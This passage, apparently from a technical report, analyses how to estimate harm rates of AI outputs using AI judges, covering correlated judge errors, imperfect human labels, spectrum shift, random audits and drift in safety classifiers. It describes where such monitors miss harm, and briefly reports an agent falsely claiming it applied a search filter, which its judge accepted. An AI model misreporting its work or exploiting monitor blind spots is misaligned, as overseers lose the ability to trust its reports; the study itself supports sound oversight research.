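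The standard latent class model performed badly when Zhang and Martinez fitted it to 42 combinations of judge, prompt and test set and compared the results with human labels. None of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, contained the human-label value. If we treat wrong answers as harmful outputs, this rate is the judge's miss rate, or one minus sensitivity. The model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, typically by 0.31.

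This happens because a judge with correlated answers usually gives the same verdict all ten times, whether or not it is right. Ten independent answers would agree that often only if the judge were almost perfect, so the standard model estimates both error rates as close to zero and treats nearly every unanimous verdict as correct. In simulations, its estimate of prevalence was about as biased as one from a simple majority vote.

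To fix this, they give each item its own probability of a positive verdict, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean depends on the true label and whose spread depends on ρ. For harm, the mean would be Se for harmful outputs and 1 − Sp for harmless ones. The number of positive verdicts then follows a beta-binomial distribution, so a judge can be consistently wrong about some items and consistently right about others. The error rates mean the same as before, and the model has only one extra parameter.

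That parameter raises the number of verdicts needed from three to five. Four verdicts give four free proportions, one fewer than the number of possible counts from 0 to 4, and the model has four unknowns. But the equations can have two solutions. In one of their examples, these two sets of values produce exactly the same distribution of four verdicts:

| Harm rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correlation |
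|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

A fifth verdict tells them apart.

On the balanced test set, the beta-binomial model's 95% intervals contained the true prevalence and the true false acceptance rate in about 90% of cases. But its intervals for the false acceptance rate were 0.53 wide on average, compared with 0.04 for the standard model. On the harder set, the beta-binomial model's interval for the false acceptance rate contained the true value in only 57% of cases, mostly because some judges were no better than chance.

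Strong correlation between verdicts on the same item limits how much the beta-binomial model helps, even when its assumptions hold exactly. Zhang and Martinez simulated a judge whose two error rates added up to 0.25. With ten verdicts per item, their model underestimated this total by 0.10 when ρ was 0.75 and by 0.19 when ρ was 0.90. Six of the seven real judges had correlations above 0.7 on the balanced set under the standard prompt.

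The accuracy of the estimated prevalence depended mainly on Youden's J:

| Youden's J | Settings | Average error in prevalence, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 33.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 2.7 |

The developer's judge, with a J of 0.79, would fall near the boundary between the last two rows. Even an error of 2.7 points is larger than the harm rate of 2.5%. The comparison is rough, because correct answers made up 49% of one test set and 24% of the other, and each set had at most 150 items. But the study gives no evidence that repeated verdicts can measure a rare harm.

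Labels for 10% of items also reduced the average error in prevalence, from 12.2 to 2.7 points among judges that were better than chance. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the labelled items to match the true mix of right and wrong answers. They recommend using a small labelled sample to estimate J before relying on a model without labels. For a developer who needs only a rate and can label a random sample, they recommend methods such as prediction-powered inference, which require weaker assumptions.

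### Limits on dependence

The developer can limit how strong the dependence is instead of choosing one form for it. Ameur and colleagues do this for three judges that grade whether an AI agent has completed a task. They assume that the three covariances and the third moment each differ by at most a tolerance Γ from their values under conditional independence. They then keep every success rate for which some set of judge accuracies satisfies this condition.

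In their simulated example, the true success rate was 0.525. The calculation that assumed independent errors gave 0.502, with no interval to indicate that it might be wrong, since the error came from dependence rather than a small sample. When they set Γ large enough to cover the dependence they had built into the simulation, the range was 0.413 to 0.597. Half that tolerance gave 0.457 to 0.547, which still contained the true rate.

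The smaller tolerance succeeded here but is not guaranteed to in general, and a developer would not know which tolerance is large enough. The verdicts cannot determine Γ, because the same covariances can come from accurate judges with independent errors or from less accurate judges with shared errors. Ameur and colleagues therefore require Γ to come from another source, such as human labels or a range fixed in advance. Without such a source, they would report the independence estimate with a curve showing how the answer changes as Γ grows.

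For the developer's three judges, a tolerance of 0.001 gives harm rates from 1.8% to 3.5%, all below the 4% limit. A tolerance of 0.0082, just enough to allow for the 200 unrecognised conversations, gives about 0.8% to 7.9%. Minimum values for one judge's sensitivity and specificity give a narrower range, 1.0% to 5.0%, which holds however the judges' errors are related. If the developer has good evidence for those minimum values, the panel adds little unless there is also good evidence that the judges share few errors.

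Ameur and colleagues also compared the three-judge method, which uses no human labels, with a random audit, in which people label 10% of the agent's runs and the analyst uses these labels to correct predictions for the rest. As they made the judges' errors more dependent, the three-judge method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. The audit's error stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points, because its validity depends on random sampling and correct labels, not on how the judges err. Ameur and colleagues recommend using the audit as the main estimate whenever there is a budget for human labels, and the panel of judges as a sensitivity analysis.

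## Errors in the human reference labels

Audits and validation sets both treat human labels as the truth, even though people also mislabel outputs. A validation set therefore measures how often the judge agrees with people. Medical researchers call the results apparent sensitivity and apparent specificity. The developer's 0.80 and 0.99 are apparent figures, and so are the accuracies of GPT-4 and Claude-2 in the toxicity study, which took expert labels as correct.

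### Why a good judge can appear to miss nearly half the harm

Suppose people label 10,000 random live conversations, of which 250 are harmful. They correctly label 90% of the harmful conversations and 99% of the harmless ones, so they label 225 harmful conversations and about 98 harmless ones as harmful. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, whose errors are unrelated to theirs, flags 180 of the 225 and about 1 of the 98. Measured against the human labels, the judge appears to catch 181 of 323 harmful conversations, or 56%.

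In general, let v be the share of validation outputs that are truly harmful, h₁ the people's sensitivity and h₀ their specificity. If people and judge err independently given the true label, then

apparent Se = [v·h₁·Se + (1 − v)(1 − h₀)(1 − Sp)] / [v·h₁ + (1 − v)(1 − h₀)]

The 56% is a weighted average of the judge's flag rate on conversations that people correctly labelled harmful and its flag rate on those they labelled harmful by mistake. The 25 harmful conversations that people missed do not affect it, because the judge flags 80% of the harmful conversations people found, whether they found all of them or only some. The whole drop from 80% to 56% comes from people's false positives. Their false-positive rate is only 1%, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 39 to 1, so mistakes make up 30% of the harmful labels.

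The next table keeps the people's and the judge's error rates fixed and varies how common harm is in the validation set. The last column uses the apparent figures to correct the flag rate on live traffic where 2.5% of conversations are harmful and the judge flags just under 3%:

| Truly harmful in validation set | Mistakes among harmful labels | Apparent Se | Apparent Sp | Corrected live harm rate |
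|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52% | 0.39 | 0.989 | 5.0% |
| 2.5% | 30% | 0.56 | 0.988 | 3.2% |
| 16.7% | 5% | 0.76 | 0.974 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.79 | 0.918 | below zero |

Adding harmful examples to the validation set nearly fixes the problem with the sensitivity estimate but creates a worse one with the specificity estimate. When one in six outputs in the set is harmful, about 2% of the outputs that people label harmless are actually harmful. The judge correctly flags most of these, but each flag is counted as a false positive. This raises the judge's apparent false-positive rate from 1.0% to 2.6%, a rate that would account for nearly all the flags on live traffic.

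In the second row, the validation set has the same mix as live traffic, and the corrected rate of 3.2% is exactly the share of conversations that people would label harmful. This holds however the errors are related, because the flag-rate equation still holds if we replace the true labels with human ones. Random audits and prediction-powered inference also estimate this share rather than the true harm rate. Here, human false positives add about 1 percentage point to the harm rate, and human misses subtract 0.25 points.

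The developer can check whether such label errors are plausible. If people had missed 10% of the harmful outputs in the 1,200-output validation set, independently of the judge's errors, about 21 of the 1,000 outputs they labelled harmless would be harmful. The judge would have flagged about 18 of those 21, but it flagged only 10 of the 1,000 in total. So either people missed less than 10% of the harmful outputs, or they tended to miss the same ones as the judge.

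### When people and judge make the same mistakes

The second possibility is more worrying. In one of the panel examples, 453 conversations were harmful, but 200 of them contained a kind of harm that no judge recognised. Suppose this harm is dangerous medical advice in a calm, professional tone, and the people labelling the validation set don't recognise it either. They find only the other 253 harmful conversations, of which the judge catches 80%. The judge's sensitivity therefore appears to be 0.80 when it is really 0.45, so the corrected harm rate is 2.5% when the true rate is 4.5%.

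The judge's apparent sensitivity depends heavily on how much its errors overlap with the human labelers' errors. With the error rates of the first example, a judge that really catches 80% of harm appears to catch 56% if its errors are independent of the labelers'. It appears to catch 92% if it makes as many of the same mistakes as possible, on both harmful and harmless conversations.

Each kind of label error pushes the corrected harm rate in a particular direction:

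| Label error | Judge's apparent accuracy | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| People call a harmless output harmful, judge passes it | Sensitivity too low | Too high |
| People miss a harmful output, judge flags it | Specificity too low | Too low |
| People and judge both miss a harmful output | Sensitivity too high | Too low |
| People and judge both call a harmless output harmful | Specificity too high | Too high |

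For a developer who wants to show that harm is below a limit, the second and third rows are the dangerous ones.

### Sharp bounds from an imperfect reference

An analyst who knows how accurate the human labelers are, but not how their errors relate to the judge's, can still bound the judge's accuracy. Filip Obradović derives the narrowest possible bounds in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*. In his simplest example, two tests agree on 90% of cases, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and the reference test has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. If the disagreements are exactly the reference's errors, the new test is perfect. If the new test repeats all the reference's errors and the disagreements are additional errors of its own, its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8. A conventional study would report 0.9 for both and could never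 show that the new test is better than the reference.

The same reasoning works for the 10,000 labelled conversations. The developer sees that people labelled 323 conversations harmful, and that the judge flagged 181 of those and about 117 of the rest. Given the people's error rates, 250 conversations are harmful. People missed 25 of these and wrongly labelled about 98 other conversations harmful. In the worst case, the judge flagged all 98 conversations wrongly labelled harmful and none of the 25 that people missed, so it caught about 83 of the 250, or 33%. In the best case, it flagged none of the 98 and all of the 25, so it caught 206, or 82%.

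Sensitivity and specificity rise or fall together here. The judge raised about 298 flags in total, so each additional flag on a harmful conversation means one fewer false alarm. If sensitivity is 0.33, specificity is 0.978, and if sensitivity is 0.82, specificity is 0.991. The possible pairs lie on a straight line between these two points. Separate limits on each rate would also allow a sensitivity of 0.33 with a specificity of 0.991, but a judge with those rates would have raised only about 175 flags.

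This matters for the harm rate because sensitivity and specificity rise together along the line, so their effects on the estimate partly cancel. Suppose the judge flags 4% of next month's conversations and is as accurate as before:

| Next month's flag rate | Harm rate, pairs on the line | Harm rate, separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.8%–5.8% | 2.3%–9.4% |
| Just under 3%, as before | 2.5% | 1.0%–6.3% |

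In the second row, the line gives a single value because every pair on it must reproduce the labelled sample's flag rate at that sample's harm rate. Obradović proves that ignoring the line widens the bounds on prevalence unless the test's accuracy is known exactly.

He applies the method to data from two studies that compared BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 antigen test, with laboratory PCR tests. He assumes that PCR never gives a false positive but detects only 90% of infections. He also assumes that when PCR misses an infection, the antigen test is more likely than not to miss it too, since a swab from the same part of the body may contain no virus.

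| Study | People | Apparent sensitivity | Bounds on sensitivity | Bounds on specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation study, with symptoms | 460 | 84.6% | 76.1–80.0% | 98.5–100% |
| Independent study, with symptoms | 929 | 81.9% | 73.7–74.4% | 99.7–100% |
| Independent study, no symptoms | 877 | 68.8% | 61.9–66.9% | 99.4–99.7% |

In the first row, PCR found 117 infections. If its sensitivity was 90%, there were 130 infections in total. The antigen test caught 99 of the 117. It was also positive for 5 people who tested negative by PCR. Anywhere from none to all of these 5 were infected, so the antigen test caught between 99 and 104 of the 130 infections and missed 20% to 24%. Its instructions reported that it missed 15.4%, and 8.3% in interim results. The regulator required an estimated sensitivity of at least 80% for authorisation.

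The antigen test looked better than it was, unlike the judge that appeared to catch 56%, because the reference was assumed to miss infections rather than produce false positives. The assumption about shared misses doesn't change the first two rows, where few people tested positive only on the antigen test. In the third row, it lowers the upper bound on sensitivity from 71.2% to 66.9%.

The assumed 90% sensitivity for PCR matters much more. If it were 80%, the bounds in the first row would be about 68% to 71%. One of Obradović's two sources for the 90% used three other laboratory methods to retest negative samples from people who tested positive soon afterwards. It counted the first result as a miss if at least two of the three were positive. But if a swab had picked up no virus, all three would probably have missed the infection too, so the true sensitivity of PCR may be lower. The other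 source, a review of published studies, also gave 90%, by counting people with symptoms who tested negative at first and positive later.

### Giving people their own error rates

A Bayesian analysis can treat the human labelers' sensitivity and specificity as unknown and put priors on them, as it does for the judge. The labelers then act as a second judge. In a single population, the pattern of agreement between two judges cannot determine all five unknowns (the harm rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity), even if their errors are independent. The priors therefore have to supply the missing information, however many outputs people label.

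The 10,000 labelled conversations show how much depends on the prior for the people's specificity. If their sensitivity is 0.90 and errors are independent, each of these rows fits the counts of verdicts and labels exactly:

| People's specificity | Judge's sensitivity | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.987 | 0.92 | 2.2% |
| 0.990 | 0.80 | 2.5% |
| 0.995 | 0.66 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 3.6% |

The usual practice of treating human labels as error-free amounts to a prior that puts all its weight on labellers who never make mistakes. A more realistic prior needs evidence about the labellers, such as their accuracy on outputs that a specialist panel has already classified. The analysis should also allow for errors that the labellers and the AI judge share.

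### What second readings buy

When harm is rare, false positives cause most of the error, so the cheapest remedy is often to have specialists reread every conversation labelled harmful. In the first example, they would reread 323 of the 10,000 conversations. If they make no mistakes, they confirm 225 as harmful, and the judge's measured sensitivity returns to 0.80. The estimated harm rate becomes 2.25%, which is slightly low because it still leaves out the 25 harmful conversations that the original labels missed.

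Many teams would instead adjudicate only the cases where the judge and the first reader disagree, about 258 here. That also recovers most of the missed harm, giving a sensitivity of 0.82 and a harm rate of 2.5%, but it leaves every error that the two share uncorrected. Obradović cites a 1999 paper in which Alula Hadgu criticises discrepant analysis, a version of this practice in medicine, as biased and unscientific. Rereading all the outputs labelled harmful would at least expose shared false alarms, but to find shared misses, specialists must also read some of the outputs that both the judge and the first reader passed.

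Repeated labelling helps if people's mistakes are independent. The majority verdict of three such labellers would have a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.9997, and the judge's apparent sensitivity would rise from 0.56 to 0.79. The gain is smaller when people find the same outputs confusing. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, had ten people check each label that a language model had assigned. For model responses, individual verdicts matched the label 72.6% of the time and the majority verdict matched it 82.7% of the time. If the ten verdicts had been independent, each with a 72.6% chance of matching, the majority would have matched about 89% of the time. The shortfall could come from mistakes that people share, or from errors in the model's labels, which would cause mismatches however many people checked them.

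### When there is no single true label

All these methods assume that each output is either harmful or harmless and that people sometimes mislabel it. But two careful readers may disagree because they have different standards for what counts as harmful. More labels reduce the effect of careless mistakes, but when readers' standards differ, they only give a more precise estimate of how many readers hold each view.

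People often seem to label borderline cases differently. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had two or more people label 225 prompts, chosen largely because a strong safety classifier had got similar ones wrong. Cohen's kappa for harmful versus safe was 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People agreed most on clear-cut cases, so agreement on ordinary traffic would probably be higher. Language models also disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and predicts more conflict between people.

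Even experts can disagree enough to change the measured harm rate. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had two mental-health experts independently label about 90 counselling responses and compared each expert's labels with those of the same AI judge. The judge's flags were correct 93.8% of the time according to one expert and 81.8% according to the other. The published percentages imply that the first expert called 82 of 91 responses harmful and the second 67 of 90. The harm rate in this small sample was therefore 90% or 74%, depending on the expert, before accounting for any error by the judge.

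Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases where a rater may regard more than one label as reasonable. Most rating tasks hide this by making raters pick one label. Suppose 30% of raters think only "harmful" fits an output, 30% think only "harmless" fits, and 40% would accept either. If a quarter of those who accept either pick "harmful", 40% of the labels will be "harmful". A second output, for which 40% of raters think only "harmful" fits and 60% think only "harmless" fits, would get the same labels, even though 70% of raters would accept "harmful" for the first output and only 40% would for the second.

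Variation in human labels can come from different interpretations, lapses of attention, and the way people choose when forced to pick one option. Even with no lapses, forced choices provably cannot reveal the distribution of interpretations unless the options cover every view a rater might hold, for example by including "maybe".

A case study in an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows how much this can change a harm rate. The researchers used online comments that raters had labelled for toxicity, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters would accept that label. The dataset did not record which labels raters would have accepted, so the researchers assumed that a rater who had chosen "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic" with a probability of 5%. This doubled the estimated share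 of toxic comments. The assumption adds at most five percentage points to the share of a comment's raters who would accept "toxic", so about as many comments must have been within five points below the threshold as at or above it.

The choice of judge can also depend on how raters pick a single label when several seem reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual validation method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by asking raters for every label they considered reasonable. In simulations from an earlier version of the paper, one rating per output with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per output with an incomplete set.

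Modeling human error rates can make the harm estimate worse if the model treats disagreement as error. If one doctor and four lay readers label medical advice, and only the doctor sees the danger, the model will treat the doctor's warnings as false alarms. Ilia and Aziz reduce this problem by giving each answer a probability of being correct, partly to allow for different perspectives. They studied factual questions, and even there kappa between two people was only 0.75 on ambiguous questions, compared with 0.88 on a standard trivia set.

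The practical remedy is for the developer to specify whose judgement defines harm and how many of those people must agree. Suppose all five specialists on a panel would call 120 of the 10,000 conversations harmful, at least three would call 250 harmful, and at least one would call 480 harmful. The harm rate is then 1.2%, 2.5% or 4.8%, depending on the definition, and only the last exceeds the 4% limit. Choosing a definition is a policy decision that cannot be settled by measuring the judge's accuracy more precisely.

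## From the validation set to deployment traffic

Even if the human labels were correct, the developer would learn only how the judge performs on the validation set. A judge catches some kinds of harm more often than others, so its measured sensitivity is an average weighted by each kind's share of the harmful validation outputs.

Suppose the judge catches 95% of blatant harms and 35% of subtle ones. If three quarters of the harmful validation outputs are blatant, its sensitivity on the validation set is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. If only a quarter of the harmful live conversations are blatant, its sensitivity on live traffic is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.50. Although the judge is the same, the lower sensitivity raises the harm rate implied by 300 flags from 2.5% to 4.1%, which is above the developer's limit.

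A test's sensitivity and specificity may not carry over from one population to another, a problem known as a spectrum effect. In medicine, a test that detects advanced disease well may miss early disease, so it looks better on hospital patients than in a screening programme. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein drew attention to the problem in 1978, and *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) cites them on it.

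### More harm or harder cases

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if harm becomes more or less common, as long as the mix of cases among harmful outputs, and among harmless ones, stays the same. Lee and colleagues tested this in a simulation that held the true rate in the traffic at 50%, varied the rate in the validation set from 25% to 75%, and compared five estimators. Only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. One of the others assumes that flagged outputs are harmful as often in live traffic as in the validation set, and that the same is true of passed outputs. It would give the developer an estimate of 0.03 × 160/170 + 0.97 × 40/1,030, or 6.6%.

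The simulation assumed that the judge's verdict depends only on the true label. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style may also influence a judge, in which case the correction fails if these differ between the two data sets.

The amount of harm and its difficulty often change together. Suppose 400 of 10,000 conversations with an old model are harmful, 300 blatantly and 100 subtly. The developer trains a new model that produces 30 blatant harms and 100 subtle ones, so the true harm rate falls from 4.0% to 1.3%. The judge now catches only 49% of the harm. A correction that still assumes a sensitivity of 0.80 estimates the new harm rate at 0.8%, which exaggerates the improvement.

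### The size of the error

Ameur and colleagues derive the error that remains with unlimited data when an analyst carries a judge's accuracy over from a validation set to other traffic:

bias = [θ(Se in traffic − Se in validation) + (1 − θ)(Sp in validation − Sp in traffic)] / J

Here θ is the true harm rate in the traffic and J comes from the validation set. In the example, θ is 4.1%, sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and specificity stays at 0.99. The bias is 0.041 × (−0.30)/0.79, or −1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is 2.5% instead of 4.1%.

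A one-point change in specificity again matters far more than a one-point change in sensitivity. If live traffic contained more violent fiction and specificity fell by one point, to 0.98, the estimated harm rate would be biased upward by about 1.2 points. The two errors could cancel, but the developer would have no reason to expect that.

The bias depends on how unevenly the judge performs across types of harm, as well as on its average performance. A judge that caught 60% of both blatant and subtle harms would have the same sensitivity on any mix of the two. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict can make its performance more uneven. If its errors on repeated runs were independent within each type, a majority of three would catch 99% of blatant harms but only 28% of subtle ones. The gap between validation and live sensitivity would then grow from 30 percentage points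 to about 36.

Ameur and colleagues simulated four AI agents that produced different kinds of runs. They gave the correction the judge's exact average accuracy on the validation mix, so the only remaining systematic error came from applying that average to other agents. The bias in an agent's estimated success rate reached 24.5 percentage points. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time on average, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. The simulation shows that the method can fail badly, but it doesn't measure how often real agents differ this much.

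### Evidence from AI agents

Some real judges seem to be much less accurate on longer tasks. Ameur and colleagues cite figures for AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-browsing runs that experts have labelled as successful or not. Three judges accepted 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest. These rates are sensitivities in the benchmark, which treats success as the positive class, but they become specificities if a failed run counts as harmful and harm is the positive class.

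Ameur and colleagues took the figures from an earlier analysis of the benchmark's public data, but they did not identify or rerun that analysis. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) breaks down its results by task set instead. Its GPT-4o judge accepted 94.6% of successful runs on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in office software, but 55.8% on WorkArena++, which requires planning over several steps. This is consistent with the finding about length, although the task sets also differ in other ways.

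In the published results for WorkArena++, the judge accepted about 13% of all runs and experts accepted 15%. Correcting the 13% with the judge's published accuracy on WorkArena gives 6.7%, which is much further from the experts' rate than the uncorrected figure. The 6.7% is rough because the accuracy estimate comes from only 37 successful and 27 failed WorkArena runs.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model it is judging. Fiedler found that one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on another's. Li studied 35 coding agents whose patches (proposed changes to a program) had already passed or failed the program's own tests. One judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, accepted between 7.5% and 95% of an agent's failed patches, depending on the agent. On the same tasks, the three judges accepted a larger share of stronger agents' failed patches, with an average rank correlation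 of 0.82. If this pattern holds for harm, a judge validated on an old model will miss a larger share of a stronger model's harmful behavior.

One possible reason is that stronger agents describe their failures more convincingly. Lù and colleagues report that one agent failed to apply a search filter but claimed that it had, and the judge accepted the claim. Li tested this explanation by showing judges the coding agents' final messages, but found no evidence that the judges accepted more failed patches.

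Li also compared 20 pairs of successive agent versions. The uncorrected judges misestimated the change in success rate by 3.8 percentage points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. Mistakes that a judge makes equally often on both versions only shrink the measured difference between them. The correction removes this shrinkage, but it also magnifies the error from any change in the judge's error rates, because it divides by J, which was only about 0.2 to 0.4 for a typical agent. Half of the changes in success rate were smaller than five points, so there was often little shrinkage to remove.

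A discounted prior on sensitivity would not solve this problem, because it widens the interval but leaves it centred near the validation figure even if the judge's accuracy on live traffic is much lower.

### Reweighting by case type

If the developer knows what makes cases difficult, it can correct each type of conversation separately and add up the results. The type must be visible in every conversation, so "subtle harm" will not do, because nobody knows in advance which conversations are harmful. Suppose explicit wording is a good proxy for blatant harm, and specificity is 0.99 with or without it:

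| | Conversations | Flags | Sensitivity | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit wording | 2,000 | 116 | 0.95 | 102 |
| No explicit wording | 8,000 | 184 | 0.35 | 306 |

The total is 408 harmful conversations, which recovers the 4.1%. The developer needs both harmful and harmless validation outputs of each type, because both error rates can vary between types. If the false-positive rate in the second row were 1.5% instead of 1%, the estimate from the 184 flags would be 191 harmful conversations instead of 306.

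Splitting the validation set also leaves fewer labels for each estimate. Only 50 of its 200 harmful outputs are subtle, so the 95% interval for the judge's sensitivity to them is about 0.22 to 0.48. This uncertainty alone means the estimated harm rate could be from 3.2% to 6.0%. Reweighting removes the bias only if the judge is equally accurate on validation and live conversations of the same type. The developer therefore has reason to define types narrowly, but doing so requires more labels.

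Ameur and colleagues show how quickly this demand grows. They divided simulated agent runs into 48 types by length, task and tool use, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each type. The types that met this requirement covered only 21% of the traffic with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error was 7.7 percentage points, partly because the method used overall accuracy for the remaining types. At a harm rate of 2.5%, finding five harmful examples in each of 48 types would take about 9,600 labels on randomly chosen runs, even if every type were equally common.

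### Traffic that the validation set does not cover

Alternatively, we can let the harm rate of types without enough labels take any value from 0 to 1. Let ν be the contribution of the covered types to the overall rate, and ρ the share of traffic in the uncovered types. The overall rate then lies between ν and ν + ρ. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, ν is 0.445 and ρ is 0.20, so the range is [0.445, 0.645], which contains the true rate of 0.525. Assuming that the judge is as accurate on long runs as on short ones gives an estimate of 0.431, which is below the range.

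The range is 20 points wide because 20% of the traffic is uncovered. For a developer with a 4% limit, even a few per cent of uncovered traffic would usually make the range too wide to be useful. The developer can narrow it by assuming limits on the judge's accuracy. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 conversations are in a language without validation labels, and the judge flags 30 of them. If the judge catches at least half the harm in that language, at most 60 of these conversations are harmful, so they add at most 0.6 percentage points to the harm rate, compared with at most 20 without the assumption.

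### Labelling a random sample of live traffic

The developer can avoid the problem by having people label a random sample of live conversations. Prediction-powered inference then works as intended. It was misleading in the running example only because the validation set contained far more harm than live traffic.

A more general version, which Ameur and colleagues use, averages the following quantity over all conversations:

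m + (R/φ)(Y − m)

Here m is a prediction of the probability of harm, based on the judge's verdict and other features. R is 1 if a person labels the conversation and 0 otherwise, Y is the human label, and φ is the probability that the developer selects the conversation for labelling. Dividing by φ weights each labelled conversation to represent similar ones that nobody labelled. The average is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the developer knows φ and does not use a conversation's own label to compute its m. In the four-agent simulation, random audits kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

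The developer's 1,200 labels would be more useful in a random audit of live conversations than in the validation set. If 2.5% of live conversations are harmful, the audit without the judge gives a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 3.4%. Chen and colleagues describe a tuned form of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge more weight when its verdicts follow the human labels more closely. If the judge catches 80% of harmful conversations, their formulas imply an interval of about 1.9% to 3.2% for the same audit.

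The selection probability need not be the same for every conversation. Suppose people read all 300 flagged conversations and a random 900 of the 9,700 that the judge passed, so each harmful conversation among the 900 stands for about 11. The judge raises 300 flags in both columns of this table:

| | Judge catches 80% | Judge catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful among 300 flagged | 203 | 204 |
| Harmful among 900 passed | 5 | 19 |
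| Estimated harm rate | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 95% interval | 2.2%–3.3% | 3.3%–5.2% |

The developer can tell the two situations apart using the audit, but not using the flags alone. The audit doesn't require values for sensitivity or specificity, so the developer doesn't need a prior or bounds for them. In the first column, the whole interval is below the 4% limit, so the developer has an answer. In the second, the interval contains the limit, so the developer needs more labels.

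*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, shows why it is worth auditing one's own traffic. Its judge had a specificity of 65.4% on an outside data set. The researchers then labelled 100 of their own agents' runs, half of them flagged by the judge, and weighted the results to match the full set of runs they had sampled from. This gave a specificity of 90.5%, which they used in their correction. The outside figure would have implied more than three times as many false alarms.

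An audit still depends on correct human labels, and it covers only the traffic the sample came from. A new model has no live traffic before release, so the developer has to audit its replies to simulated or replayed conversations and assume that these conversations resemble real ones.

The rarer the harm, the more labels an audit needs. A simple random audit needs roughly 15/θ labels to estimate a harm rate θ to within half its value. That is about 600 labels at a harm rate of 2.5%, 15,000 at 0.1%, and 1.5 million at one in 100,000. Reading all the flagged conversations helps with the harm that the judge catches but not with the harm it misses. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the judge would miss about 2 of the 10 harmful conversations in 10,000. A sample of 900 passed conversations would probably contain neither, and finding one would more than double the estimate. Very rare harms therefore require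 an approach based on upper limits.

The judge also saves less labelling when the aim is to compare two models. In Li's audits of 80 tasks, using the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval for the difference between two agents by only 5% for coding agents and 13% for web agents.

### Drift

The mix of cases also changes over time as users find new ways to misuse a system and the developer updates the model. The company that supplies the judge may change it too. An estimate that was right at launch can therefore become wrong without anyone noticing. In the running example, the number of harmful conversations in live traffic could rise from 253, mostly blatant, to 408, mostly subtle, and the judge would still flag 300 conversations.

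Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, make the same point about safety classifiers that block harmful messages, since harm that gets through does not raise the number of blocks. Instead of counting blocks, they train a small model on the classifier's internal activity to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. A sustained rise in likely errors triggers an alarm, and the developer then labels a sample of recent traffic.

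The tests gradually added ten kinds of material that the small model had not seen in training. The alarm detected all ten, but typically only once the new material made up 11.5% of traffic. Harmful material that the classifier had missed made up about 10% to 40% of each kind, so missed harm could have reached roughly 1% to 5% of traffic before the alarm. For a developer with a 4% limit, that could be too late. The method also requires access to the classifier's internals and can miss changes that do not affect its error estimates.

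Another common check is to rerun the judge on a fixed set of labelled outputs. Li points out that this can detect a change in the judge but not a new kind of mistake on the new model's outputs, because the fixed set contains none of those outputs. To detect such mistakes, the developer needs labels for outputs from current traffic.

Ordinary 95% intervals do not allow for a developer who audits continuously, checks the interval after every batch and stops when it falls below the limit. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits with a check after each of 3,000 runs, and the ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. They recommend a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals designed to contain the true rate at every check, which did so in 99.5% of the audits. This guarantee requires a stable harm rate, so the developer has to start a new sequence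 after each model update and cannot rely on an old one if users' behaviour has changed.

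## Upper bounds on rare severe harms

Suppose the developer is also worried about a more serious harm, such as usable instructions for making a weapon. The judge flags 40 outputs in a million for it. At rates this low, a random audit would need far too many labels. The judge's flags can still support an upper limit on the harm rate, but they give no useful lower limit.

### When false alarms could explain every flag

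The Rogan–Gladen correction subtracts the judge's false-positive rate from its flag rate, so it works only if the error in the estimated false-positive rate is small compared with the flag rate. Suppose the judge passes all 3,000 harmless outputs in a validation set. If its false-positive rate is f, the probability of that result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when f is about 0.1%. At the 95% confidence level, the validation set therefore rules out only false-positive rates above about 0.1%.

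If something never happens in m independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability f is about 3/m. This is the rule of three, and it works because the chance of seeing no events, (1 − f)ᵐ, is close to e⁻ᶠᵐ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05.

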